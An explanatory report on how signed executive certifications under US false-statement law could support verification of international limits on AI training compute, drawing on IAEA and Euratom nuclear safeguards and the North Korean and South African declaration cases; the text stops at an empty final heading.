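# Signed executive certifications as evidence in international AI inspections

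## What a signature adds to a declaration

A signed executive certification is a written statement in which a named company officer affirms that the information the company has given a public authority is true and complete. An officer who signs knowing otherwise faces a criminal penalty. National regulators already ask for such statements, for example from companies that file for review of a foreign investment. An international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could use them too, because it would need some way to check what developers report about their own work. If an executive had certified each company's report, any later evidence that contradicted it (an inspector's findings, a record from the computer hardware, an employee's testimony) could help to convict a person of a crime as well as to show that a country had broken the agreement.

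### An invented case

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP. In January, a chief executive signs a statement that during the previous year no run exceeded the limit, the largest used 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all training took place at three listed data centres.

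In June inspectors read the activity logs of 2,000 chips at one of those sites and find that the chips spent 20 days on what looks like a single job. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the job took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the limit. If the chips averaged 25 per cent, it took about 0.86 × 10²⁴, which is legal but still more than the company reported.

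The company's account of its runs and sites is a **declaration**, a formal account of activities, sites or quantities that a state or company gives to a verifying body, in this case the inspectorate. The **certification** is the executive's signed statement that the account is true and complete, with a legal penalty for a knowing falsehood. The declared figures form the **baseline** against which inspectors compare what they later observe. The gap between 0.6 and 1.4 is a **discrepancy**, a difference that measurement error may or may not explain. A discrepancy is far from proof of guilt, since the chips may have spent part of the 20 days answering customers' queries, or the logs may have merged two jobs. Inspectors ask for an explanation, test it, and then close the matter or escalate it, a process called **discrepancy resolution**.

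Inspectors also have to separate **correctness** from **completeness**. A declaration is correct if what it contains is accurate, and complete if it contains everything the rules required. The company in the example could have reported every run at its three sites accurately and still have trained a much larger model at a fourth. Inspectors can test correctness by checking the sites a declaration lists, but to test completeness they must search places it does not list, and they can never search everywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, counts an uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the basic difficulties of checking AI agreements. One reliable log can refute the claim that no run exceeded the limit, but even a thousand clean logs cannot prove it, because a larger run may have gone unreported.

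### The elements of the offence

Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code (18 U.S.C. § 1001) is the general US law against lying to the government. Violations carry up to five years in prison, or eight in terrorism cases. *False Statements to the United States Government*, a set of model jury instructions from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, divides the offence of making a false statement into five elements. Prosecutors must prove each one beyond reasonable doubt.

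| Element | What a signed certification supplies | What prosecutors still need |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant made a statement | The signer's name, the date, the exact words and the addressee | Little, unless the signer disputes the signature |
| The statement was false | A precise claim to test | Logs, measurements, documents or witnesses that establish what happened |
| It was material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision or function | A form can name the decision that depends on the figure | Usually only the rules under which the agency works |
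| The defendant acted knowingly and wilfully | A printed warning makes it hard to plead ignorance that lying was unlawful | Evidence that the signer knew the claim was untrue |
| The matter fell within the government's jurisdiction | A form can cite the agency and the law | A law that gives the agency authority over the subject |

Section 1001 does not require a signature. Courts apply it to oral and written statements alike, so an unsigned false declaration could also be a crime. A signature removes most of the dispute over who made the statement, which can otherwise be lengthy in a large company.

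The jury instructions define a false statement as one that was untrue when the defendant made it and that the defendant knew was untrue at the time. If the invented company's engineers cross the limit in March, its January certification remains true because it covered the previous year. Certifications are therefore best suited to facts about a period that has ended, and an agreement that relied on them would need new ones at regular intervals.

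Loose wording can defeat a prosecution. The Sixth Circuit has held that a conviction cannot rest on an ambiguous question when the answer may be literally correct, and the phrase "training run" is open to more than one reading. A company that trained one model in two stages of 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations each could say that neither stage exceeded the limit. But in *United States v. Brown*, the same court upheld a conviction for an implied falsehood. It reasoned that a person who uses an official document also asserts whatever the statute, regulations and announced policies behind that document necessarily imply. If the regulations counted successive stages of one model as a single run, the company's defence would be much weaker. Much of the case therefore depends on how the definitions were written, years before anyone signs a declaration.

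Section 1001 also punishes concealment, but prosecutors must then show that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact and hid it by a trick, scheme or device. A certification of completeness makes an omission simpler to prosecute, because an executive who leaves the fourth data centre off the list and signs that the list is complete has made an affirmative false statement.

The hardest element to prove is knowledge. A chief executive does not read chip logs and will normally sign what the staff have prepared, so her signature proves that she adopted the statement but not what she knew. The law softens the knowledge requirement a little. Juries may infer knowledge from circumstances, and the commentary to the instructions cites a conviction that the court upheld because the defendant had deliberately ignored a high probability that a food stamp application contained a material falsehood.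 An executive who arranges not to be told is therefore at some risk, but one who asked reasonable questions and got false answers should be acquitted, even if the logs contradict the declaration.

Her acquittal need not end the case, because prosecutors can also charge someone who causes another person to make a false statement. In a prosecution over a political campaign's filings, the trial judge told jurors to consider whether the defendant knew he was causing the campaign to file something false. An engineer who gave an unsuspecting chief executive an invented compute total could face a similar charge. The signed page would still help investigators trace the numbers back to the people who supplied them.

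### A working model from foreign investment law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign transactions for national security risks, already uses a certification of this kind under 31 CFR 802.202 (FindLaw, *§ 31.802.202 Certification*). That rule is part of the Committee's regulations on land and buildings, which the Treasury Department proposed in September 2019 under a law that widened the Committee's powers (Federal Register, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate*, 2020).

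The rule defines a certification as a written statement signed by the filing party's chief executive officer "or other duly authorized designee." The signer certifies, under the penalties of section 1001, that the filing fully complies with the governing statute, the regulations and any agreement with the Committee. The signer also certifies that the filing is accurate and complete in all material respects about both the transaction and the party, including the party's parents, subsidiaries and other related entities described in the filing. A corporation's designee may be any officer or director with actual authority to certify on its behalf.

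Most of this would carry over to AI with few changes. "Accurate and complete" is how company lawyers phrase the two tests that inspectors apply to a declaration, correctness and completeness. The definition also has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", so the signer asserts the facts outright, although a prosecutor must still prove knowledge under section 1001.

Other parts fit less well. Any officer or director may sign, so a company could choose someone who has nothing to do with training models and is genuinely ignorant of it. An AI rule would do better to specify which post must sign, and perhaps to require a second signature from whoever controls the computing budget. It would also need to define carefully which related entities the certification covers. If the fourth data centre belonged to an affiliate that the declaration did not mention, the company's lawyers would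 argue that the certification did not cover it.

### Why the treaty finding falls on a state

The Committee belongs to one government, which can write the form, receive it and prosecute the signer. International inspectorates have no such powers over individuals. Treaties bind the states that join them, and when an inspectorate finds something wrong, it ordinarily concludes that a country has broken its obligations. Harack and colleagues define verification as a process by which member states assess each other's compliance.

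Draft AI treaties follow the same pattern. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* is part of a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants advanced AI development halted. It sets numerical limits for "each Party, and entities within its jurisdiction". Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and runs above 10²⁴ are allowed only under special exceptions with international oversight. Companies are among these entities, and their government must control them and answer for them to other countries.

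International law holds individuals criminally responsible for a short list of grave acts, such as genocide and war crimes, but not for reporting a false compute total. The institute's draft in *If Anyone Builds It* goes somewhat further than most. It includes a comment on Article IX, which covers checking restricted research, that parties may wish to explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity. That is a suggestion for future negotiation, and such a grave charge would be ill suited to a misreported number.

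Creating a personal offence therefore requires national law. Each country that joined would have to require the declaration, prescribe the certification and attach a penalty, and its courts would need power over the signer. In the United States, section 1001 might already supply the penalty. The Sixth Circuit reads the section's jurisdiction element broadly. An agency has jurisdiction when it has power to exercise authority in a matter, even without complete control, and prosecutors need not show that the government received the statement directly. Section 1001 would probably cover a declaration that a company gave to an international inspectorate, so long as Congress had given some federal agency authority over such declarations. If Congress had not, there would be serious doubt about whether the jurisdiction element was met.

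A country may be in breach of the treaty even though no executive is guilty, because everyone who signed believed the figures. A government may also have done everything the treaty required if it discovers a company's lie, reports it to the inspectorate and prosecutes the executive.

Personal liability deters companies from deceiving their own governments, but it does little when the government itself wanted the illegal training run. Prosecutors would not want to bring the case, and the executive might fear refusing to sign more than signing. The signed declaration might still provide a written record that a later government could use.

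### AI agreements in late 2026

No treaty in force gives an international inspectorate the right to check AI training, but governments have begun to ask for steps in that direction. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland on 21 September, urges UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. It also asks for mandatory testing before companies release their most capable models. By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, as had the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

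Three of those absentees joined a separate text in November. Nine heads of state or government, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as did the chief executives of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration names verification as one of the areas that need immediate results, but creates no inspectorate. By signing, the executives committed their companies to future conduct, such as disclosing known risks and keeping the means to shut a model down. Unlike a certification, their signatures make no claim about past training runs that an inspector could show to be false.

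Twenty-nine countries signed an AI treaty of a sort in July 2026, founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States looks unlikely to join any global scheme for now. In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected outright the idea of a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

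Researchers have published many designs for verifying an AI agreement, but none of the prominent ones appears to ask a named executive to sign the company's declaration under criminal penalty. The designs mostly rely on evidence that does not depend on the company's word. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they require little or no access to the suspected country, that country's permission, or special rules for advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies on American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with read-only access to staff communications and work logs. The most recent design, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how to turn broad policy goals into concrete, checkable claims. An executive's certification would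 also need such claims, because a vague one could not support a conviction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats self-reporting as a complement to verification, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that it cannot replace outside oversight. The UN paper also comes closest to personal attestation, since one of its four routes is to protect whistleblowers so that employees can "credibly attest to their employers' claims". But those employees would speak voluntarily and with legal protection, whereas an executive would be compelled to certify and could be prosecuted.

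The gap in personal liability has drawn attention in company law. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint named for the US statute passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, objects that AI companies report on their own capabilities and safety tests without independent verification "or personal liability for misrepresentation". It covers company disclosures about products and does not extend the argument to treaty declarations.

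## Nuclear safeguards: the operator's books against the inspector's measurements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation linked to the United Nations, has compared declarations with measurements since its first field inspection in 1962. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons, work known as safeguards. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreements with the agency that follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines the technical terms.

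These agreements rely on material accountancy (bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium), supported by seals and cameras. The inspectors' technical conclusion is a statement of how much material the operator could not account for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. The agency does not try to establish who was responsible for a loss.

### From the plant's records to the inspector's sample

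Before a hypothetical plutonium fuel factory receives any plutonium, the government sends the IAEA design information covering the factory's location, capacity and layout, the route material will take through it, and the operator's plans for measuring that material. The agency uses this information to divide the site into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. Inspectors may visit to confirm that the building matches the design.

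Once the factory is running, its staff keep two kinds of record. The accounting records list each receipt and shipment, batch by batch, with weights and composition. The operating records show where those figures came from, and include instrument calibrations, laboratory results and a description of how staff carried out each stocktake. INFCIRC/153 requires the operator to keep both for at least five years. The government uses these records to prepare inventory change reports, which it must send within 30 days of the end of any month in which stocks changed.

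The operator counts and measures everything on site, typically once a year. The government then has 30 days to send a material balance report, with a physical inventory listing that describes every batch. Inspectors come during the stocktake or shortly after. They compare the reports with the factory's records, count items, read serial numbers and examine seals. The count of finished fuel assemblies, which are sealed and numbered, should match the records exactly. Powders, liquids and gases need weighing and chemical analysis, and there are usually too many containers for inspectors to measure them all.

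They therefore draw a random sample. The IAEA glossary gives the basic formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers someone would have to empty to get the amount inspectors want to detect. Suppose the factory holds 50 containers, each with about 2 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A thief would have to empty four containers. Inspectors need to check 22 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the emptied containers, and eight for a 50 per cent chance.

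The calculation assumes that the thief empties whole containers and that the instruments never miss an empty one. A thief who took 3 per cent from each of the 50 would leave a shortfall in every container, but one too small for a quick radiation reading to detect. Inspectors therefore do rapid checks on many containers and precise laboratory analysis of material from a few.

### What the balance shows

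After the stocktake, the operator and the agency calculate material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. In practice "receipts" includes every kind of increase, and "shipments" every kind of decrease, such as measured waste. If the factory began the year with 100.0 kg of plutonium, received 50.0 kg, shipped 48.0 kg and ended with 101.2 kg, the result is

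100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

Some gap is normal in a plant that handles powder or liquid, because every weighing and analysis has an error. The figure can also be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained plutonium. To judge the 0.8 kg, analysts combine the errors in all four terms into one standard error. Independent errors combine by their squares, so four of 0.15 kg each would give √(4 × 0.15²) = 0.3 kg.

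With a standard error of 0.3 kg, the gap is 2.7 standard errors from zero. The agency traditionally sets its alarm at either two or three standard errors, here 0.6 kg or 0.9 kg, so this balance would trigger the alarm only at the lower limit. The choice depends on how many false alarms the inspectorate will tolerate. When operators are honest, the lower limit flags about one balance in 22 and the higher limit about one in 370.

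If nothing was missing and the error estimate was sound, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 130 balances. That does not make the chance that someone took plutonium 129 in 130, because the operator may have underestimated the error, mistyped a weight or left powder in the pipework. Plutonium that remains inside equipment after a shutdown, known as hold-up, is difficult to measure, and staff may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

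The estimate of measurement error matters as much as the gap between the books and the measurements. The glossary lists the accuracy that plants were expected to achieve, based on experience in the 1970s. For plutonium fuel fabrication, the standard error is 0.5 per cent, or 0.5 kg on an inventory of about 100 kg, so a gap of 0.8 kg would be unremarkable. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the figure is 1 per cent. A plant that handled 800 kg between stocktakes would therefore have a standard error of 8 kg, enough for a bomb. A thief could take several kilograms from such a plant without falsifying the books and rely on measurement error to hide the loss. The glossary calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

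A balance that closes perfectly is weak evidence of honesty, because the operator supplies all four terms. An operator who had removed the missing 0.8 kg could bring MUF to zero by reporting a closing inventory of 102.0 kg, or by overstating the plutonium in waste drums that nobody checks. Each opening figure comes from the previous stocktake, in a chain that goes back to the country's initial report. Plutonium that a government left out of that report would not appear in any later balance, which is why inspectors tested the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa so closely.

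The MUF also does not contradict a signed certification, because the material balance report discloses it. An executive who certified this report would have told the authorities that 0.8 kg was unaccounted for. The gap is still a reason to investigate.

### What the inspector's own measurement shows

Inspectors need their own measurements to test the operator's figures. Suppose the factory's inventory listing gives 2.00 kg for one container and inspectors measure 1.94 kg. If the combined standard error of the two measurements is 0.02 kg, the difference of 0.06 kg is three standard errors. A difference at least this large would happen by chance about once in 370 comparisons if the container held what the operator declared.

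This is a discrepancy, like the gap in the AI company's chip logs. It suggests that the container held less plutonium than the operator declared, but either side's instrument may have been badly calibrated. Repeating the measurement reduces random error but doesn't correct a scale that always reads low, so inspectors check both sides' instruments against reference material of known composition.

The number of comparisons also affects how surprising one bad result is. If inspectors measure 22 containers and set a false alarm rate of 1 per cent for each, an honest operator has about a one in five chance of triggering at least one. A pattern across the sample is more informative. If the 22 containers were short by 0.06 kg on average, the same shortfall across all 50 would come to 3.0 kg. Replacing the operator's closing inventory of 101.2 kg with the inspectors' estimate of 98.2 kg would raise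 the missing amount from 0.8 kg to 3.8 kg. But if the entire 0.02 kg error came from a consistent bias, the estimated shortfall would have a standard error of 1.0 kg.

The comparison works only if the operator has committed to a figure before the inspectors measure. If he could wait for their result and copy it into his books, the two figures would always agree. He could cheat almost as easily if he knew in advance which containers they would choose, by refilling those and leaving the others short. Inspectors therefore choose containers from a list the operator has already prepared.

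Some fuel plants go further and use what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. The operator sends details of receipts, work in progress, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases daily. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, when the operator has already declared what they should find.

Honest operators sometimes need to change a declared figure, for instance after a better laboratory analysis. The IAEA model agreement allows corrections but requires each one to identify the entry it corrects, so inspectors can see what the operator first declared. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary warns that an operator can use unverified corrections or inflated waste figures to adjust material unaccounted for (MUF) to a desired value.

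A prosecutor would need the original declaration for much the same reason. The 0.06 kg shortfall would still be poor evidence of a lie, since the signer probably never weighed the container. An internal laboratory sheet that recorded 1.94 kg before somebody entered 2.00 kg in the accounts would be much stronger evidence. It would show that someone at the factory had the lower figure in time to declare it, and investigators could then ask whether the signer had seen it.

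### From discrepancy to anomaly

The agency first tries to explain a discrepancy. Inspectors look for copying mistakes, late entries, faulty calibrations, unrepresentative samples and material held up in equipment. They compare the accounting records with the operating records, take further measurements and may ask the government to clarify its reports. For a shipment, they can compare the sender's figure with the receiver's. The agency closes a discrepancy when it can attribute it to an innocent cause or accepts another satisfactory explanation.

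An anomaly is more serious. The IAEA defines it as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the country. A significant inventory difference counts as a possible anomaly as soon as the evaluation reveals it. Refusing inspectors access, tampering with their seals or cameras, and making significant unreported changes to a plant's design also count as possible anomalies. A smaller inconsistency can become one if follow-up work fails to resolve it.

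The agency first sends the government a statement, usually within 60 days of an inspection, that lists any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. A second statement, giving the MUF for each balance area, normally follows within 60 days of the end of the month in which inspectors verified the stocktake. If the government's explanations are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, with access to additional information or places. It must consult the government first, and a dispute over access can go to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

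The Board receives a report on safeguards in all countries every year, but the Director General, who heads the agency, can report a problem sooner. If he reports that a country must take some essential and urgent action, the Board can call on its government to act without delay, even during a formal dispute. If the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may report the country to the UN Security Council, but it must first give the government every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

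That finding requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. The Board only has to conclude that the agency cannot rule out that someone took plutonium. A government that obstructs inspectors may therefore face consequences because evidence is missing, whereas in a criminal trial missing evidence normally helps the defendant.

Confidentiality is another obstacle for prosecutors. The IAEA model agreement forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions such as reports to the Board. The inspected government receives the results, so a prosecutor there could ask for them. If that government was complicit, prosecutors elsewhere would have no right to them.

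### Who answers for the figures

Under IAEA agreements, the government must maintain the national accounting system and submit the reports, although most of the figures come from plant operators. If the figures are false, the country has broken its agreement.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), to which the EU's member states belong, places duties directly on operators. The current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025) and replaced a 2005 regulation. The old reporting forms remain in use until October 2028, according to the Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI.

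An operator must describe a new installation to the Commission at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due. It must then report inventory changes within 15 days of the end of each month and take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last. It must record what it did to "recognise, investigate and solve" discrepancies, so it has to document its own inquiry before inspectors begin theirs. It must send a special report as soon as it believes material may have been lost.

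One provision of the European Commission regulation separates submitting a declaration from being responsible for it. For each site, the national government appoints a representative to collect information and send the Commission a general description. The operators remain responsible for the description's correctness and completeness, except for buildings that involve no nuclear material, for which the government is responsible.

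Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lets the Commission punish operators that break these rules. Its sanctions, in order of severity, are a warning, the withdrawal of benefits such as financial or technical assistance, up to four months under outside administration, and the removal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material. Losing control of a plant for four months is a heavy penalty for a company, but none of the sanctions includes imprisonment. The Commission does not have to prove what a particular manager knew.

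The United States comes closest to requiring a personal certification. An authorised official at each plant signs the forms that report transfers of nuclear material (Form 741) and material balances (Form 742) to the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because these federal agencies have authority over the material, section 1001 would cover a knowingly false entry.

| | IAEA agreements | Euratom | US Forms 741 and 742 |
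|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The government, using operators' records | The operator | The plant, through an authorised official |
| Who answers for false figures | The country | The operator, usually a company | The company, and any person who knowingly made the false statement |
| Most serious consequence | A report to the UN Security Council and loss of IAEA assistance | Removal of nuclear material | Up to five years in prison under section 1001 |

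The three arrangements can coexist. The Commission may pass operators' data to the IAEA, so one stocktake can support both a case against a company and a finding against a country. An AI agreement could likewise use one set of figures and attach separate duties to the government, the company and the signer.

### Applying the nuclear tools to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She assessed them on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and how soon they could be ready. She presented the study at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

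Krawec discusses three tools in detail. A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and similar material scored highest, because independent researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reporting by AI developers scored in the middle, since companies already publish some information about their models but could stop. A confidential list of all the chips, servers, memory and other equipment in a data centre, the equivalent of a physical inventory listing, scored low. She considers the idea sound, but no central body has the power to demand such lists. She recommends that verifiers combine open sources, company disclosures and outside checks such as inspections, so that each can corroborate the others.

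Her low score for inventories reflects the lack of an institution more than any difficulty in counting. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so an honest list should match the inspectors' count exactly. Diverting plutonium reduces the stock, but a company can use its chips for a forbidden training run and still have every one in the rack, so inspectors would also need records of what the chips had computed.

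## North Korea and South Africa: was the first declaration complete?

The IAEA starts all later balances of a country's nuclear material from the country's initial report. South Africa submitted its report in October 1991 and North Korea in May 1992. Inspectors had seen little of either country's earlier nuclear work. In both cases, the agency's own figures disagreed with the report in a way that could mean bomb material was missing. Inspectors eventually traced the South African discrepancy largely to poor record-keeping, but they never resolved the North Korean one.

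Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether declarations were correct. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, former officials recall coining the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the Director General's office, after debating whether "correctness" already implied "completeness".

### One separation or several?

North Korea's initial report of 4 May 1992 listed a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon, north of the capital, as the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from the waste. Officials told Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, that it had run only once, in the spring of 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the declared yield as about 100 grams, while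 other accounts give 90. Both figures are far below the 8 kg benchmark for one bomb. The IAEA kept the details confidential, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament.

The claim of a single run in 1990 was precise enough to test. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also swabbed the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle freshly purified plutonium.

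The wipes gave dates. Reactor plutonium includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio between the two starts again from zero and then grows:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

where t is the number of years since separation. In mid-1992, plutonium separated in 1990 should have shown a ratio of about 0.10. Plutonium from 1989 would give about 0.16, and plutonium from 1991 about 0.05. The method works on a trace of material and does not depend on how much the plant made. A wipe that mixed old and new plutonium would give an age somewhere in between, so the case for several separations depends on samples that yield different dates. The agency's results, Albright reports, suggested separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

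The waste also contradicted North Korea's declaration. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Reprocessing is chemical and treats all forms of plutonium alike, so the finished product and the traces left in the waste should contain the same share of plutonium-240 if they came from the same fuel, but the shares differed. The agency also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium. In a briefing to the UN Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published, Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch suggested that North Korea had both plutonium and waste that it had not declared.

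The tests measured proportions, so they did not reveal how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors considered two possible sources for the extra plutonium: a Soviet-supplied research reactor, which might account for a few tens of grams, and the reactor at Yongbyon, which could account for several kilograms. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* quotes a worst-case estimate of 8 to 9 kg of undeclared plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor.

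North Korea replied that old waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied across the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements in the glove boxes. North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only once was therefore very probably false, though inspectors could not tell from the samples whether it had hidden enough plutonium for a bomb.

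North Korea had allowed the wipes voluntarily, two years before the agency required them. The former inspectors in PNNL's oral history believe North Korean officials did not know what laboratories could learn from the wipes. The agency had only recently gained access to the technique, through its work in Iraq.

### The demand for special inspections

Waste was the best way to find the missing quantity because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared separation would have left around 20 cubic metres, while separating 8 kg would have left 1,600.

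In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the plant and saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures later showed that the building had a lower floor, which someone had since buried under landscaping. At a second location, workers had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. The agency asked to return and take samples. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that it could not ignore the pictures because its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report.

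The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Inconsistencies begin to appear |
| 30 November to 1 December 1992 | Blix puts them to North Korea's minister of atomic energy in Vienna |
| 9 February 1993 | The agency formally requests a special inspection of both sites, together with historical records |
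| 25 February | The Board of Governors calls the access "essential and urgent" |
| 12 March | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers it to the Security Council |

The agency had never before demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site. Officials had been reluctant to demand one because doing so amounted to an accusation. Blix had first tried for months to arrange an informal visit under North Korea's earlier invitation to see any site.

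The Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal of access. Blix had reported that North Korea was breaking the articles on inspections and cooperation, and that the agency therefore could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not need to decide whether the report of 4 May was false, or who was responsible if it was.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. Inspectors could still have tested fuel rods from known positions in the reactor core to learn whether the rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea maintained, or had replaced others that had been sent for reprocessing. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core and refused to let inspectors select rods. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but by then nobody could tell where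 in the core a rod had been. On 2 June the agency declared the measurement impossible. North Korea expelled the last inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*.

### South Africa's missing uranium-235

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. Its president ordered their destruction in February 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. By 6 September, workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, notes that South Africa's initial report, submitted on 30 October, listed the uranium but did not mention the weapons programme.

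*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), by three IAEA safeguards officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes the investigation that followed. South Africa did not have to declare its past uses of the uranium, but the agency had to establish that all of it was on the list. Inspectors therefore needed to know how much the enrichment plants had ever produced.

They began with the uranium-235. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys it, so the amount in the natural uranium fed into a plant should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the depleted uranium left over. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and makes 400 kg of product at 90 per cent, containing 360 kg. The other 351 kg should be in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.35 per cent. If the recorded concentration is 0.32 per cent,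 some 32 kg appears to be missing. That is more than 25 kg, the equivalent benchmark for uranium-235, but a small error in measuring the depleted uranium would produce the same discrepancy.

The balances for both South African plants showed apparent discrepancies in a direction that could mean uranium-235 was missing. The pilot plant had made the bomb material between 1978 and 1989, while a larger semi-commercial plant had made fuel for power stations. Neither result greatly surprised the inspectors. The pilot plant's managers had measured its valuable product carefully, but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. The IAEA reported the discrepancies in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) and said it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

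### Rebuilding the plant's history

Inspectors could not settle the question from the leftovers, so they estimated what the pilot plant could have produced. They went through several thousand operating records that listed, for each day, the separation units running, the rate at which uranium entered the plant, and the composition of what went in and came out. They compared these with electricity consumption, available from 1980 onwards, and with technical papers on chemical losses specific to the plant. Former operators and scientists explained the plant's faults and how they had tried to fix them.

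The inspector who made the estimate recalls in PNNL's oral history that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own. He therefore could not adjust his assumptions, even unconsciously, to match it. Forensic agencies from several countries, including the FBI, tested whether the records were genuine by dating samples of the paper and ink, and their results agreed. The inspector had never doubted the records, because after enough reading he could recognise the habits of the people who had kept them.

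The investigation depended on some luck, because the South African plants had kept many of their records since the mid-1970s, although they were required to keep them for only five years. An AI agreement that allowed companies to delete chip logs after a few months would make this kind of reconstruction impossible.

By September 1993 the apparent discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially, partly because inspectors re-examined records of uranium that staff had recovered after the plant closed. The IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude, in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount. That amount was still classified in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). An outside study, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in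 South Africa* (2015), estimates that the plant made about 990 kg.

The semi-commercial plant took longer. Inspectors found that for one period its operating records showed far more uranium-235 going to the waste store than its accounting records did, because the accountants had used inaccurate nominal values. Samples from the stored uranium confirmed the operating records, and von Baeckmann and colleagues report that correcting the accounting values essentially removed the discrepancy.

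### What cooperation concealed

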